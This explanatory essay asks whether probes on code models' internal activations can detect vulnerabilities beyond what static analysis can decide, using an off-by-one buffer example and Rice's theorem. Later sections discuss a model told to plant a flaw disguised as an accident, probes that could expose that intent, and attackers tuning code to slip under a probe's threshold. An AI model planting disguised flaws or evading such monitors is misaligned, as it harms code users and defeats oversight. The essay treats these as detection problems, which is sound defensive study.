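# Can reading a code model's internals reveal program properties that static analysis cannot decide?

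## Programs, program analyzers and models whose internals can be read

Static analysis examines a program's text, without running the program, to learn how it will behave. Compilers do a little of it when they print warnings, and security teams run more thorough tools over whole codebases. The questions people most want answered, such as whether a program can crash, ever stops or does its job, mostly concern semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does when it runs and not on how it is written. Rice's theorem, discussed in the next section, makes such questions undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm, however well engineered, answers them correctly for every program.

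Language models offer another kind of evidence about programs, and they also increase the need for it. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. It also cites audits that found security weaknesses in 24–29% of AI-generated Python and JavaScript snippets. Human reviewers cannot keep up at that rate. One can ask a model whether a piece of code is safe and take its stated verdict. If the model's weights are available, one can also record the numbers it computes while processing the code and train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. The question is whether the probe catches flaws that program analyzers miss.

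### One byte past the end

A short function in C will serve as the example throughout.

```c
void save_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
    if (len > 64) return;     /* repair: len >= 64 */
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    buf[len] = '\0';
    store(buf);
}
```

The function reserves a 64-byte buffer, indexed 0 to 63. It copies a name of `len` characters into the buffer, then writes the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C. The check rejects names longer than 64 characters but allows a name of exactly 64. That name fills the buffer, so the function writes the zero byte at index 64, one byte past the end. Changing `>` to `>=` in the check fixes the bug.

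The mistake is common enough to have its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of security flaw, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. The entry, *CWE-193*, covers off-by-one errors and includes a nearly identical function, in which a loop that fills a filename buffer uses `<=` instead of `<`. It lists crashes, corrupted data and, sometimes, attackers running their own code as consequences. It also describes a real file server whose users could gain extra privileges by sending a 1,024-byte command.

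Code is insecure if someone can exploit it. Whether someone can exploit `save_name` depends partly on its context, because an attacker has to control the name and the next byte has to hold something worth overwriting.

Code is subtly wrong if it fails its specification, the statement of what it is meant to do. Suppose the specification requires the program to store names of up to 64 characters. The repaired function is then safe but wrong, because it silently drops a name it should have kept. The proper fix was a 65-byte buffer. If nobody wrote the specification down, the file does not determine whether `>=` is correct.

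Malicious code is code that someone wrote to do harm. A contributor who typed `>` by accident and one who typed it to leave a backdoor have written the same code. Whether that code is malicious depends on the author's intent, so it is not a semantic property, and no analysis of these few lines alone can tell the two cases apart.

### What an analyzer, a test and a proof would each do

A static analyzer typically builds a model of how data and control move through the program, then searches for dangerous routes, such as one from untrusted input to a memory write. Many analyzers track the range of values each variable can take, which is called interval analysis. After the check in `save_name`, `len` lies between 0 and 64. The next-to-last statement uses `len` as an index, but the largest valid index is 63, so the tool raises an alarm. This error is easy to catch, and MITRE rates automated static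 analysis as highly effective against the type. It is harder to catch when the check and the write are in different files. If every caller passes names of at most 40 characters, an alarm based on this function alone is false. A sound analyzer never reports an unsafe program as safe, but it raises false alarms as a result. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) says that verification tools aim to catch every error, even if that means many false alarms, while industrial bug finders miss some real errors to keep the alarms few. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) explains that bug finders limit false alarms because developers have to take the reports seriously.

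A test runs the program on inputs that someone chose. Here, names of 10, 63 and 65 characters work properly, and only a name of exactly 64 triggers the bug. Even then, the stray zero may land on an unused byte, in which case the test passes unless extra runtime checks cover every memory access. A failing test supplies a witness, meaning evidence for the verdict that a machine can check, in this case by running the function with length 64. Passing tests supply no comparable evidence because, as Edsger Dijkstra remarked, testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

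A proof covers all inputs at once, and a machine can check every step. Proving the write safe requires showing that `len` is at most 63 whenever execution reaches that line. The repaired check establishes this directly. The original check establishes only that `len` is at most 64, so the proof fails when `len` is 64, which is the case that causes the bug. But a proof establishes only the stated property, so a function proven to write inside the buffer may still reject names it should accept.

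### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model takes in code as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text such as `buf` or `[`. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically a few thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, write the work of one layer as a sum:

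new vector = old vector + attention + MLP

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, and researchers also call such vectors activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a prediction of the next token.

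*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, in models of this kind, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. At the `>` in `save_name`, the model has processed the declaration of the buffer but not the write. The flaw lies in the combination of the check and the write, so no hidden state before `buf[len]` can reflect both. Anyone who wants to detect the flaw from the hidden states has to choose between the one at the last token, which comes after all the others, and an average or maximum of the hidden states at all tokens.

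### Training a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and flags the code if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights usually come from logistic regression, which adjusts them to reduce prediction error on labelled examples. A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of the safe examples from that of the flawed ones and uses the difference as the weights. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) find a "vulnerability direction" this way in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*.

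Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Two flawed functions give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and their repaired versions give (1, 2) and (2, 3). The group averages are (3.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), and the probe's weight vector is the difference between them, (2, −1). The first flawed function scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and the second scores 6, while the repaired versions score 0 and 1. A threshold of 3, halfway between the groups' average scores, separates the two groups. A new flawed function at (3, 2) scores 4, and its repaired version at (2.8, 2.1) scores 3.5. The probe ranks them in the right order but flags both, so it is wrong about the repaired one.

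Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and a probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of 400 examples, even a random one. Its accuracy on the training examples is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, and it must be tested on functions that were not used in training. Wiryadi also keeps all the code from any one project on the same side of the split, so that the probe is not tested on near-duplicates of its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes another safeguard, due to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which is to train the same kind of probe on randomized labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. Distribution shift, a difference between the data that trained a probe and the data on which people then use it, remains a problem. It arises with new projects, new languages and new types of flaw.

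Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to name the property beforehand. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the weights, and the second penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. Researchers then name each direction, called a feature, by looking at the texts on which it is active. In the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, Anthropic researchers reported features for security vulnerabilities and for backdoors in code inside Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features". Because researchers infer the names from examples, they could easily mistake a direction that is active on risky-looking string functions for one that tracks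 overflows.

### Present, readable, used

The claim that a model's hidden states "contain" a vulnerability may be nearly empty or quite strong, depending on what the writer means by "contain".

When a standard language model processes a program, its hidden states almost surely hold the same information as the program's text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different inputs almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They also give an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that hidden states cannot carry more information about a property than the text does, because the model computes them from the text. The text of a self-contained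 program determines whether it ever halts, so the hidden states hold that information too, but its presence does not make the halting problem decidable.

A property is readable if a probe of some limited kind can recover it on new code, so readability depends on how much work the probe must do. An unrestricted probe could reconstruct the source text from the hidden states, run an ordinary static analyzer on it and score well, even if the language model had done none of the analysis. Pimentel and colleagues accept such results because they see no difference between learning the task and extracting the information, and they recommend always using the strongest probe available. That is right for measuring information, but here the information is present by construction, and the question is how much of the analysis the model has already done. A linear probe suits this question because it can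 do little of the analysis itself.

A further claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that the property affects its output. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a probe's success shows a correlation but not whether the model relies on the same information. Testing for use requires changing the hidden states and observing the output. In the toy example, deleting the probe's direction from the hidden state (3, 2) means subtracting 0.8 × (2, −1), which leaves (1.4, 2.8), a point that scores exactly zero. If the model's output then changes, the direction probably mattered. If the output stays the same, the model may still use the property, because, as Barez and colleagues note, it may hold redundant copies of the information elsewhere. Researchers can also add a vector to the hidden states and observe the effect on the output, which is called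 steering. Readability may be enough for an alarm system, since a filter can flag bad code whether or not the model acts on the signal.

### Two ways to score a probe

Papers in this area report two measures that sound alike and can come apart badly. Suppose a probe gives five functions these scores:

| Function | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `save_name`, original | flawed | 0.9 |
| `save_name`, repaired | safe | 0.8 |
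| `sort_list` | safe | 0.6 |
| `parse_date`, original | flawed | 0.4 |
| `parse_date`, repaired | safe | 0.3 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random flawed item scores above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Two flawed and three safe functions make six comparisons. The original `save_name` scores above all three safe functions, and the original `parse_date` scores above only its own repair, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Paired accuracy compares each flawed function only with its own repaired version, and guessing gives 50%. Here the probe ranks both pairs correctly, so its paired accuracy is 100%. Yet no threshold makes it a good detector, because any threshold low enough to catch `parse_date` also flags two safe functions.

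In eight open models and 1,618 pairs of C code, Melo and colleagues found a direction that ranked the vulnerable version above its repair in 87–88% of pairs, but the AUROC for classifying single functions peaked at about 0.65. Changing only how tokens were combined moved that AUROC by 0.117. A code reviewer can use the ranking because they have the versions before and after a change, but someone scanning an unfamiliar codebase has no repaired version to compare against and must classify each function on its own.

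Paired accuracy can also mislead because code length alone can produce a high score. In the pairs that *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) examines, the repaired version is longer 87.5% of the time, because patches tend to add code. A rule that always calls the shorter version vulnerable therefore scores 87.5%. It would also get `save_name` right, because `>=` is one character longer than `>`.

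### Reading models and writing models

A reading model judges finished code, while a writing model generates code. The same network can do either, but its hidden states differ between the two jobs because different text precedes the code. Much of the security work uses reading models for practical reasons. The most widely used coding agents are closed, as Wiryadi notes, so a company that deploys one cannot see its hidden states. It can still run an open model over the agent's output and probe the open model.

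The hidden states of a reading model depend only on the text it receives, so a reading model with a probe attached is itself a static analyzer by the definition at the start of this section. If a contributor planted the `>` in `save_name` on purpose, the code is the only evidence available to that analyzer. A writing model's hidden states also reflect the prompt and anything else that came before the code, which may not appear in the finished file. If someone instructed the model to leave a backdoor, its hidden states carry that instruction even where the code looks like an honest mistake. A probe on the model that wrote the code might therefore detect malicious intent, which a reading model may have no access to.

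Studies also differ in when they probe the model. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) trains probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, to predict whether the code will work and be secure. These probes cannot point to a faulty line because no code exists yet. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) trains its probes on finished pairs of secure and vulnerable code, then applies them while a model is generating. Good accuracy on finished code may not carry over to partial code. When a model has written only `if (len >`, whether the comparison is a mistake still depends on code it has not written, such as the size of a buffer it declares later.

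## What undecidability rules out for analyzers and for probes

For each input, a program either returns an output or runs forever, and this behavior defines the function it computes. A property of that function is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always report correctly, after finitely many steps, whether the program has the property. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, worked with the sets of numbers that programs generate, but the same argument covers the functions they compute.

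Rice's theorem covers whether a program stops on input 0, returns 0 for every input, or computes the same function as a given program, so no algorithm decides any of these. It doesn't cover whether a program contains a `while` loop, because two programs can compute the same function, one with a loop and one without. A text search can determine whether the loop is there.

### The proof

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it. Suppose someone had written a function `halts(p, i)` that always returns the right answer about program `p` on input `i`. Then anyone could write this:

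```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass      # loop forever
    return
```

`contrary` can be run on its own text. If `halts` then returns true, `contrary` loops forever, so `halts` was wrong. If `halts` returns false, `contrary` stops at once, so `halts` was wrong again. A correct `halts` therefore cannot exist. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (Karper, 2013) gives the proof in much this form and then derives Rice's theorem from it.

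For that derivation, suppose someone has an algorithm `has_property` that decides some non-trivial property of the functions programs compute. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, work with the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program has it. Call that program `good`. To find out whether a program `a` halts on an input `i`, write a new program:

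```python
def t(x):
    a(i)                      # ignore the result
    return good(x)
```

If `a` halts on `i`, then `t` always gets past its first line and computes what `good` computes, so it has the property. If `a` runs forever on `i`, then `t` never returns, like the endless loop, so it lacks the property. Feeding the text of `t` to `has_property` would therefore solve the halting problem without running `t`. No algorithm can solve that problem, so `has_property` cannot exist.

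### Buffer overflows and time limits

Rice's original theorem does not quite cover buffer overflows. If the stray zero in `save_name` lands on an unused byte, the program returns the same outputs as it would with a 65-byte buffer, so the two versions compute the same function although only one overflows. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, stress that the theorem concerns what a machine accepts, not what it does along the way. One of their examples is whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which anyone can decide by running it for seven steps.

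The trick from the proof still works if the last line of `t` becomes an out-of-bounds write:

```c
run_in_sandbox(a, i);         /* cannot overflow by itself */
buf[64] = '\0';               /* buf has 64 bytes */
```

This program overflows exactly when `a` halts on `i`, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program can overflow. Without the sandbox, `a` might itself overflow and then run forever, so the program would overflow even though `a` never halts. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans solves the same problem in a proof about viruses by redirecting the file writes of `a` to a throwaway copy of the disk.

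A time limit can make an undecidable question decidable. For example, one can decide whether a program overflows on a given input within its first million steps by running it for that many steps. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, notes more generally that a limit on time or memory depends on how a machine computes, so Rice's theorem alone cannot show that a question with such a limit is undecidable. Fox also warns that the theorem is often misread, since it rules out only an algorithm that is right about every program and leaves open whether some algorithm is right about any particular one. Rice himself remarked in 1953 that special methods would exist for particular functions.

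### What analyzers do instead

Undecidability means that an analysis cannot be automatic, certain to finish and exact all at once, according to lecture notes from the University of Oregon. Most tools give up exactness, as interval analysis does. *Static Program Analysis Part 5*, by Møller and Schwartzbach, lists array bounds checking among the applications of interval analysis.

The method makes no mistakes on `save_name`. It accepts the `memcpy` call, which writes to indices up to `len` − 1, and raises an alarm only at the write to `buf[len]`. The repaired check shrinks the interval for `len` from [0, 64] to [0, 63], which removes the alarm.

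It does worse here, where `x` lies between 0 and 63 and the buffer again has 64 bytes:

```c
int y = 63 - x;
buf[x + y] = '\0';
```

The index is always 63, so the write is safe. To subtract an interval from 63, the analyzer subtracts each end, which gives [0, 63] for `y`. To add two intervals, it adds the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together, which gives [0 + 0, 63 + 63], or [0, 126], for the index. It raises a false alarm because it kept the range of each variable but lost the fact that one goes up whenever the other goes down.

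Interval analysis is an instance of abstract interpretation, a general theory that Cousot and Cousot (1977) set out as a single account of many program analyses. Cousot (2024) traces the theory to a 1973 summer school, where Radhia Cousot watched Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing invariants, facts that hold whenever execution reaches a given point. She thought of having a machine calculate them, and intervals were the starting point because they kept the calculation feasible. The analyzer replaces the set of states a program could be in with a simpler description that covers all of them and perhaps some impossible ones. It then updates the description statement by statement, never leaving out a possible state. The analyzer is therefore sound, meaning that if this enlarged set contains no overflow, the program has none.

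In a loop, the bound on a variable could grow forever. Oh (2018), in lecture slides at Korea University, runs interval analysis on a loop that starts `x` and `y` at 0 and adds 1 to both while `x < 10`. The loop test limits `x`, but nothing directly limits `y`, so the interval for `y` grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] without end. The usual fix, widening, replaces a growing bound with infinity. A second pass, narrowing, then uses the loop test to bring `x` back to [0, 9] inside the loop. But `y` stays at [0, ∞) even though it always equals `x`, so an analyzer would raise a false alarm if the loop used `y` to index a ten-element array.

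More precise descriptions resolve these two cases. Polyhedral analysis tracks linear equations and inequalities between variables, so it can record that `x + y = 63` or that `y = x`. *Abstract Interpretation* (2021), a course handout from the French computing institute IRISA, uses it to show that every array access in an insertion sort stays in bounds. The extra precision takes more computing time, and the analysis still has limits. If `x` lies between 0 and 7, the index `x * (7 - x)` never exceeds 12, but linear constraints cannot exactly express the quadratic relation between the index and `x`.

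A sound analyzer that always finished and never raised a false alarm would decide whether programs overflow, which no algorithm can do. So every sound analyzer that always finishes raises a false alarm on some safe program. An engineer can add a special case for that program, but the new analyzer will still raise false alarms on others. The Java compiler makes a similar tradeoff. Karper points out that it guarantees the types of results by accepting only programs for which it can prove them, and so rejects infinitely many programs that would have run without error.

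### A model with a probe is a static analyzer

It might seem that a language model escapes all this because nobody programmed it with rules for analyzing code. The argument that it does not escape is short:

1. After training, a model's weights are fixed numbers, each with finitely many digits. The model computes its hidden states for a text with a finite number of arithmetic operations on those weights.
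2. A linear probe adds one more weighted sum and a comparison with a threshold.
3. The model and the probe together are therefore an algorithm that takes a program's text, never runs the program and always stops with a yes or a no.
4. No such algorithm is right about an undecidable property of every program.

So every probe gets infinitely many programs wrong. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a list of exceptions could correct them all, and the result would be an algorithm that decides an undecidable property. This holds however large the model is and however it learned. It also holds if a deep network or a sparse autoencoder feature replaces the linear probe, because each is still an algorithm.

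A digital network runs on a computer, so it cannot compute any function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. A network whose weights were real numbers with infinitely many digits could encode the answers to the halting problem in those digits, but the weights of real models typically take up 16 bits each or fewer. Randomness does not help either. If a randomized detector were right at least two thirds of the time on every program, an ordinary algorithm could calculate the detector's chance of giving each answer and return the likelier one. That algorithm would always be right, which is impossible. Fox goes further and argues from physics that no device of any kcan compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. That is a well-supported belief and not a theorem, but the limit on digital networks does not depend on it.

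If no static analysis can decide a property, a probe on the hidden states of a model reading the code cannot decide it either. The probe could still err on different programs than existing analyzers do. For example, it could be right about `buf[x + y]`, where interval analysis raises a false alarm, and wrong about an overflow that interval analysis catches easily. Only experiments can show whether probes and analyzers complement each other in this way.

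### A program that does the opposite

For any given detector, one can write down a program on which it fails. Fred Cohen did this for virus detectors in 1984, when he was a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. The program that Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describes runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the detector pronounces it clean. The same construction works for overflows:

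```c
int main(void) {
    char buf[64];
    if (!flagged(my_source))      /* the model and its probe */
        buf[64] = '\0';           /* one byte past the end */
    return 0;
}
```

Here `my_source` is the program's own text, which a program can reproduce with a standard trick. If the probe flags the program, the program exits without overflowing, so the flag was a false alarm. If the probe passes it, the program overflows.

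This counterexample is weaker when the detector is a language model, because a self-contained program has to include the whole model. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, while a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens holds a few megabytes of code, so the program is thousands of times too long for the detector to read. A shorter program could fit in the window by calling a copy of the detector installed on the same machine, but its behaviour would then depend on a file that isn't in the detector's input.

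Attackers don't need the paradox to evade a detector. Cohen observed that although some scheme can be built to detect any particular virus, a virus can also be built to get past any particular scheme. In his example, a detector looks for 1234567 in the first line of a file, and a virus evades it by using 123456 instead. He also described a virus that inserts random harmless statements into each new copy of itself. Someone who can query a probe could similarly rewrite a flawed function until its score drops below the threshold.

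### Finite windows and finite memory

The argument from Rice's theorem has a serious gap. The theorem concerns programs of any length, but a model reads only programs that fit in its window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible texts. Because that number is finite, a table exists that lists the right verdict for every text, and looking up a verdict in a table is an algorithm. Undecidability therefore does not rule out a model and probe that are right about every program that fits in the window.

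Undecidability does rule out a general method for making tables that list which programs up to a given length overflow. If a method could produce the correct table for any length, one could decide whether any program overflows by measuring its length, building the table and looking the program up. Certifying a table is no easier. For any fixed proof system that proves only truths, some programs never halt but the system cannot prove that they don't. Otherwise, searching through all possible proofs would solve the halting problem. Once the length limit is large enough to include one of these programs, the correct table contains entries that nobody can verify within that system.

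For halting, the time needed is a deeper obstacle than the size of the table. Among all programs of up to *n* bits that need no input, the number that halt takes only *n* + 1 bits to write down, so it would fit easily in a model's weights. This number can replace the table, because we can run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. But the time this takes grows faster than any computable function of *n*, while a model processes its input in a modest and predictable time.

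Computers also have finite memory, whereas Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. Evans explains that this makes halting decidable in principle, because a machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. Simulating the machine for as many steps as it has states is therefore enough to determine whether it halts. The objection is correct, but it doesn't give a practical way to decide halting, because even 1 kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and therefore 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits.

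Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, treat certain actions as security hazards and show that a tool can decide whether a program's behaviour is secure if a finite set of equations can describe it, roughly one for each state. The work required is proportional to the number of equations. The result still holds if the program may also use a stack. It fails if the program may use an unlimited tape like a Turing machine's, or if running forever counts as a hazard.

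Some finite problems fall between these extremes because they are decidable but probably hard. A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of bits and outputs one bit, so trying every input settles any question about it. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, building on work by Borchert and Stephan, study properties that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. An efficient algorithm for deciding any nontrivial property of this kind would also make factoring large integers efficient, and no efficient factoring algorithm is known for ordinary computers. This result resembles Rice's theorem, but for finite objects the properties are probably too slow to decide rather than impossible to decide.

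### Typical programs and the answer "unknown"

The strongest practical objection is that nobody needs a detector to be right about every program. Rice's theorem implies that mistakes exist, but it gives no error rate. As Evans notes, the proof relies on constructing one particular program, and a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Programmers generally write code that they and their colleagues can follow, and the reason a write stays in bounds is often only a few lines long. How well a probe does on such code is an empirical question, and undecidability has almost no bearing on it.

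Anyone who relies on typical programs, though, has to define "typical". A low error rate on one collection of code may not carry over to another, and an attacker will look for code that is not typical. There is plenty of such code, since infinitely many programs compute any given function. Fox recalls this standard result, the padding lemma, which holds because one can always add steps that do nothing.

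If an analyzer may also answer "unknown", it can be right every time it gives a definite answer. When Bergstra and Ponse allow Cohen's detector a third verdict, it returns that verdict on the self-contradicting program. Competitions for verification tools give no points for "unknown" and penalize errors heavily. Under those rules, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) found language models close to the best tools at judging termination.

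A probe can abstain too, for instance by reporting only scores above 0.9 or below 0.1, but its "safe" verdict still gives weaker assurance than a sound analyzer's. A mathematical proof about interval analysis guarantees that any program it passes does not overflow, while the only support for a probe's verdict is its error rate on some test set. A probe is therefore better suited to choosing which code people should examine first than to clearing code for release.

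### What one pass through the layers can compute

A language model also faces a much tighter limit than undecidability. In a single forward pass, each token's vector goes through the layers once. A model with 60 layers carries out about 60 rounds of attention and MLP in sequence, whether the program in front of it is trivial or horribly complicated. A longer text adds more work in parallel but does not add any rounds. Consider this fragment, with a 64-byte buffer:

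```c
uint64_t h = 1;
for (long i = 0; i < 10000000000; i++)
    h = mix(h);
buf[h % 65] = '\0';
```

Suppose `mix` scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only way to find the last value of `h` is to apply `mix` ten billion times. The write overflows if that value leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 65, and is safe otherwise. A laptop can compute the answer in about a minute, so the question is decidable. But the model's sixty rounds of computation cannot reproduce ten billion sequential steps, so a probe on its hidden states can do little better than the base rate of 1 in 65. Interval analysis raises an alarm, which is most likely false.

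William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They showed that constant-depth circuits can compute anything a transformer, the standard type of language model, computes in one pass, provided its arithmetic precision grows only slowly with the length of the text. Most complexity theorists believe such circuits cannot solve every problem that ordinary programs solve quickly. If they are right, one pass is not enough to follow an arbitrary program, even for only as many steps as its text has characters.

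The self-contradicting program gives a cruder limit that does not depend on any unproved assumption. The computation in one pass grows roughly with the square of the text's length, *n*. A long enough program could run the whole detector on itself, do the opposite of what the detector predicts, and still finish within *n*³ steps. So no detector of this kind can correctly determine for every program whether it overflows within *n*³ steps, although that question is decidable.

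These limits apply to what a model can work out about code that was not in its training data, but a model can still recall answers from training. If that data included a bug report about a widely used library, the weights may store the result of an investigation that took somebody weeks, and one pass may be enough to retrieve it.

A model that reasons at length before answering can compute more, because each token it writes becomes part of its input and allows another pass through the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of reasoning tokens may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers of a suitable kind can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time. That includes following a program for a reasonable number of steps, though not realistically for ten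 billion. With no limit on time or memory, a reasoning model could imitate any algorithm, and Rice's theorem would apply to it in full.

If the model can also run the code, the combined system is no longer a static analysis, but the undecidability remains in a one-sided form. A system that runs a program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually find an overflow if one is possible, along with an input that triggers it. If the program is safe, the search never ends, and the lack of a crash never proves that the program is safe.

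### Why a probe can help without adding information

A reading model's hidden states add no information to the program's text, but the model may have put that information into a form that a simple classifier can use. For example, suppose a variation on `save_name` must accept every name that fits in the buffer together with its closing zero byte. The buffer has either 64 or 65 bytes, and the condition for rejecting a name is either `len >= 64` or `len > 64`. Let *a* be 1 if the buffer has 65 bytes, and let *b* be 1 if the check uses `>`.

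| Buffer | Rejects if | *a* | *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | `len >= 64` | 0 | 0 | correct |
| 64 | `len > 64` | 0 | 1 | writes past the end |
| 65 | `len >= 64` | 1 | 0 | rejects a name that fits |
| 65 | `len > 64` | 1 | 1 | correct |

Together, *a* and *b* determine whether the function is correct, but a linear probe on these two numbers cannot separate the correct versions from the wrong ones. Whatever weights the probe uses, its scores for the two correct versions have the same sum as its scores for the two wrong ones, so no threshold can have both correct versions above it and both wrong ones below it. If some layer of the model also computes *c* = *a* × *b*, a linear probe on all three numbers can separate the versions perfectly, because 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*c* equals 1 for the correct versions and 0 for the wrong ones.

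Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure for this. Fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average error that any member of V can achieve when it predicts the label Y from X, where the error on one example is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest error without access to X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

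I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If the four versions in the table are equally common, a predictor without access to the code can do no better than assign a probability of one half, which gives a loss of 1 bit. A linear probe on *a* and *b* does no better, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the probe also has *c*, its loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

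If V contains every possible predictor, the measure becomes Claude Shannon's ordinary mutual information, and no processing of the text can increase it. Pimentel and colleagues' argument assumes this unrestricted V. With a restricted V, processing can increase the measure, as computing *c* did. Probes are therefore appealing partly because somebody has already paid to train a model that computes many such combinations, and the probe only has to find the useful ones. The gain is limited to what the model computes in its pass through the layers, so a probe still can't recover the scrambled index in the ten-billion-step loop.

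The same reasoning suggests that a probe may have an advantage over a sound analyzer in inferring what a programmer meant. Variable names, comments and project conventions are evidence of intent, but a tool that must prove every verdict can make little use of them. A model trained on large amounts of code may well have learned that a function called `save_name` should not silently drop names. When there is no written specification, this kind of educated guess may be the best evidence available.

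### Facts that are absent from the code

A writing model's hidden states can add information to the finished file, because they also reflect the prompt. Let C be the code, Z the hidden states and Y some fact of interest, such as whether anyone told the model to plant a flaw. Conditional mutual information measures how much Z would reduce the uncertainty about Y for someone who has already studied C as thoroughly as possible:

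I(Y; Z | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, Z)

Here H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a reading model that receives only the code, C determines Z, so the two terms are equal and the result is zero for any Y. For a writing model, the result can be anything up to H(Y | C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once the code is known.

Suppose that a model receives one of two instructions with equal probability. One is to write a function that stores a name in a 64-byte buffer. The other adds that the function should contain an off-by-one error that a reviewer would take for an accident. If the model makes the same error by accident under the honest instruction, both instructions can produce a file identical to the original `save_name`. Suppose they always do. Then no person or model that reads only the file, however capable, can do better than chance at telling which instruction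 was given, so H(Y | C) is 1 bit. If the hidden states differ reliably between the two cases, H(Y | C, Z) is 0, and the hidden states supply the entire missing bit.

With more realistic rates, the file carries some evidence of whether a flaw is deliberate. Suppose 1 request in 100 asks for sabotage and always results in the flawed check, while honest requests result in it 10% of the time. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 flawed functions come from sabotage and 990 from honest mistakes. A perfect reader of the code could conclude only that a flawed function has a 9% chance of being deliberate, which leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty per flawed function. A probe on the model that wrote the code could in principle remove all of that uncertainty, but experiments on deliberately flawed code are needed to show whether probes do so in practice.

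The advantage depends on what else the investigator has. For a given model, the prompt and the generated text together determine the hidden states, so the hidden states give no further information to someone who has a full log of the conversation. They can then help only by making a fact easier to extract. That may still matter when the relevant instruction is buried in hundreds of pages of context, or when the purpose emerges from many remarks and no single sentence states it. If training has instilled the harmful purpose, the log may not mention it at all. The weights then hold the missing fact, and the hidden states can carry traces of it because they depend on the weights.

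Rice's theorem does not cover intent, because intent is not a semantic property. A hypothetical oracle that solved the halting problem could decide whether any function overflows, but it could not tell sabotage from accident in `save_name` any better than anyone else, because the code does not contain that information. For the model that wrote the code, the same question concerns a single finished run that left a finite record. Asking whether any prompt would make the model plant a flaw is much harder, because it concerns the model's behaviour on every possible input, and a model with a million-token window has about 10^5,000,000 of them.

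## Tests on termination and the route through machine-checked proof

Termination, the property of stopping on every possible input, is the standard example of an undecidable property. In an annual public competition, verification tools try to determine whether thousands of C programs terminate. Researchers have now given language models the same programs under the same scoring rules, so the results show how much undecidability hinders termination checking in practice.

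Running a program does not settle whether it always terminates. A run that stops covers only one input, and a run that is still going after an hour might stop a minute later. *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced Meta's code model of that name, makes both points. Settling the question requires a proof that every run stops or that at least one run never does.

### Proving that a loop stops

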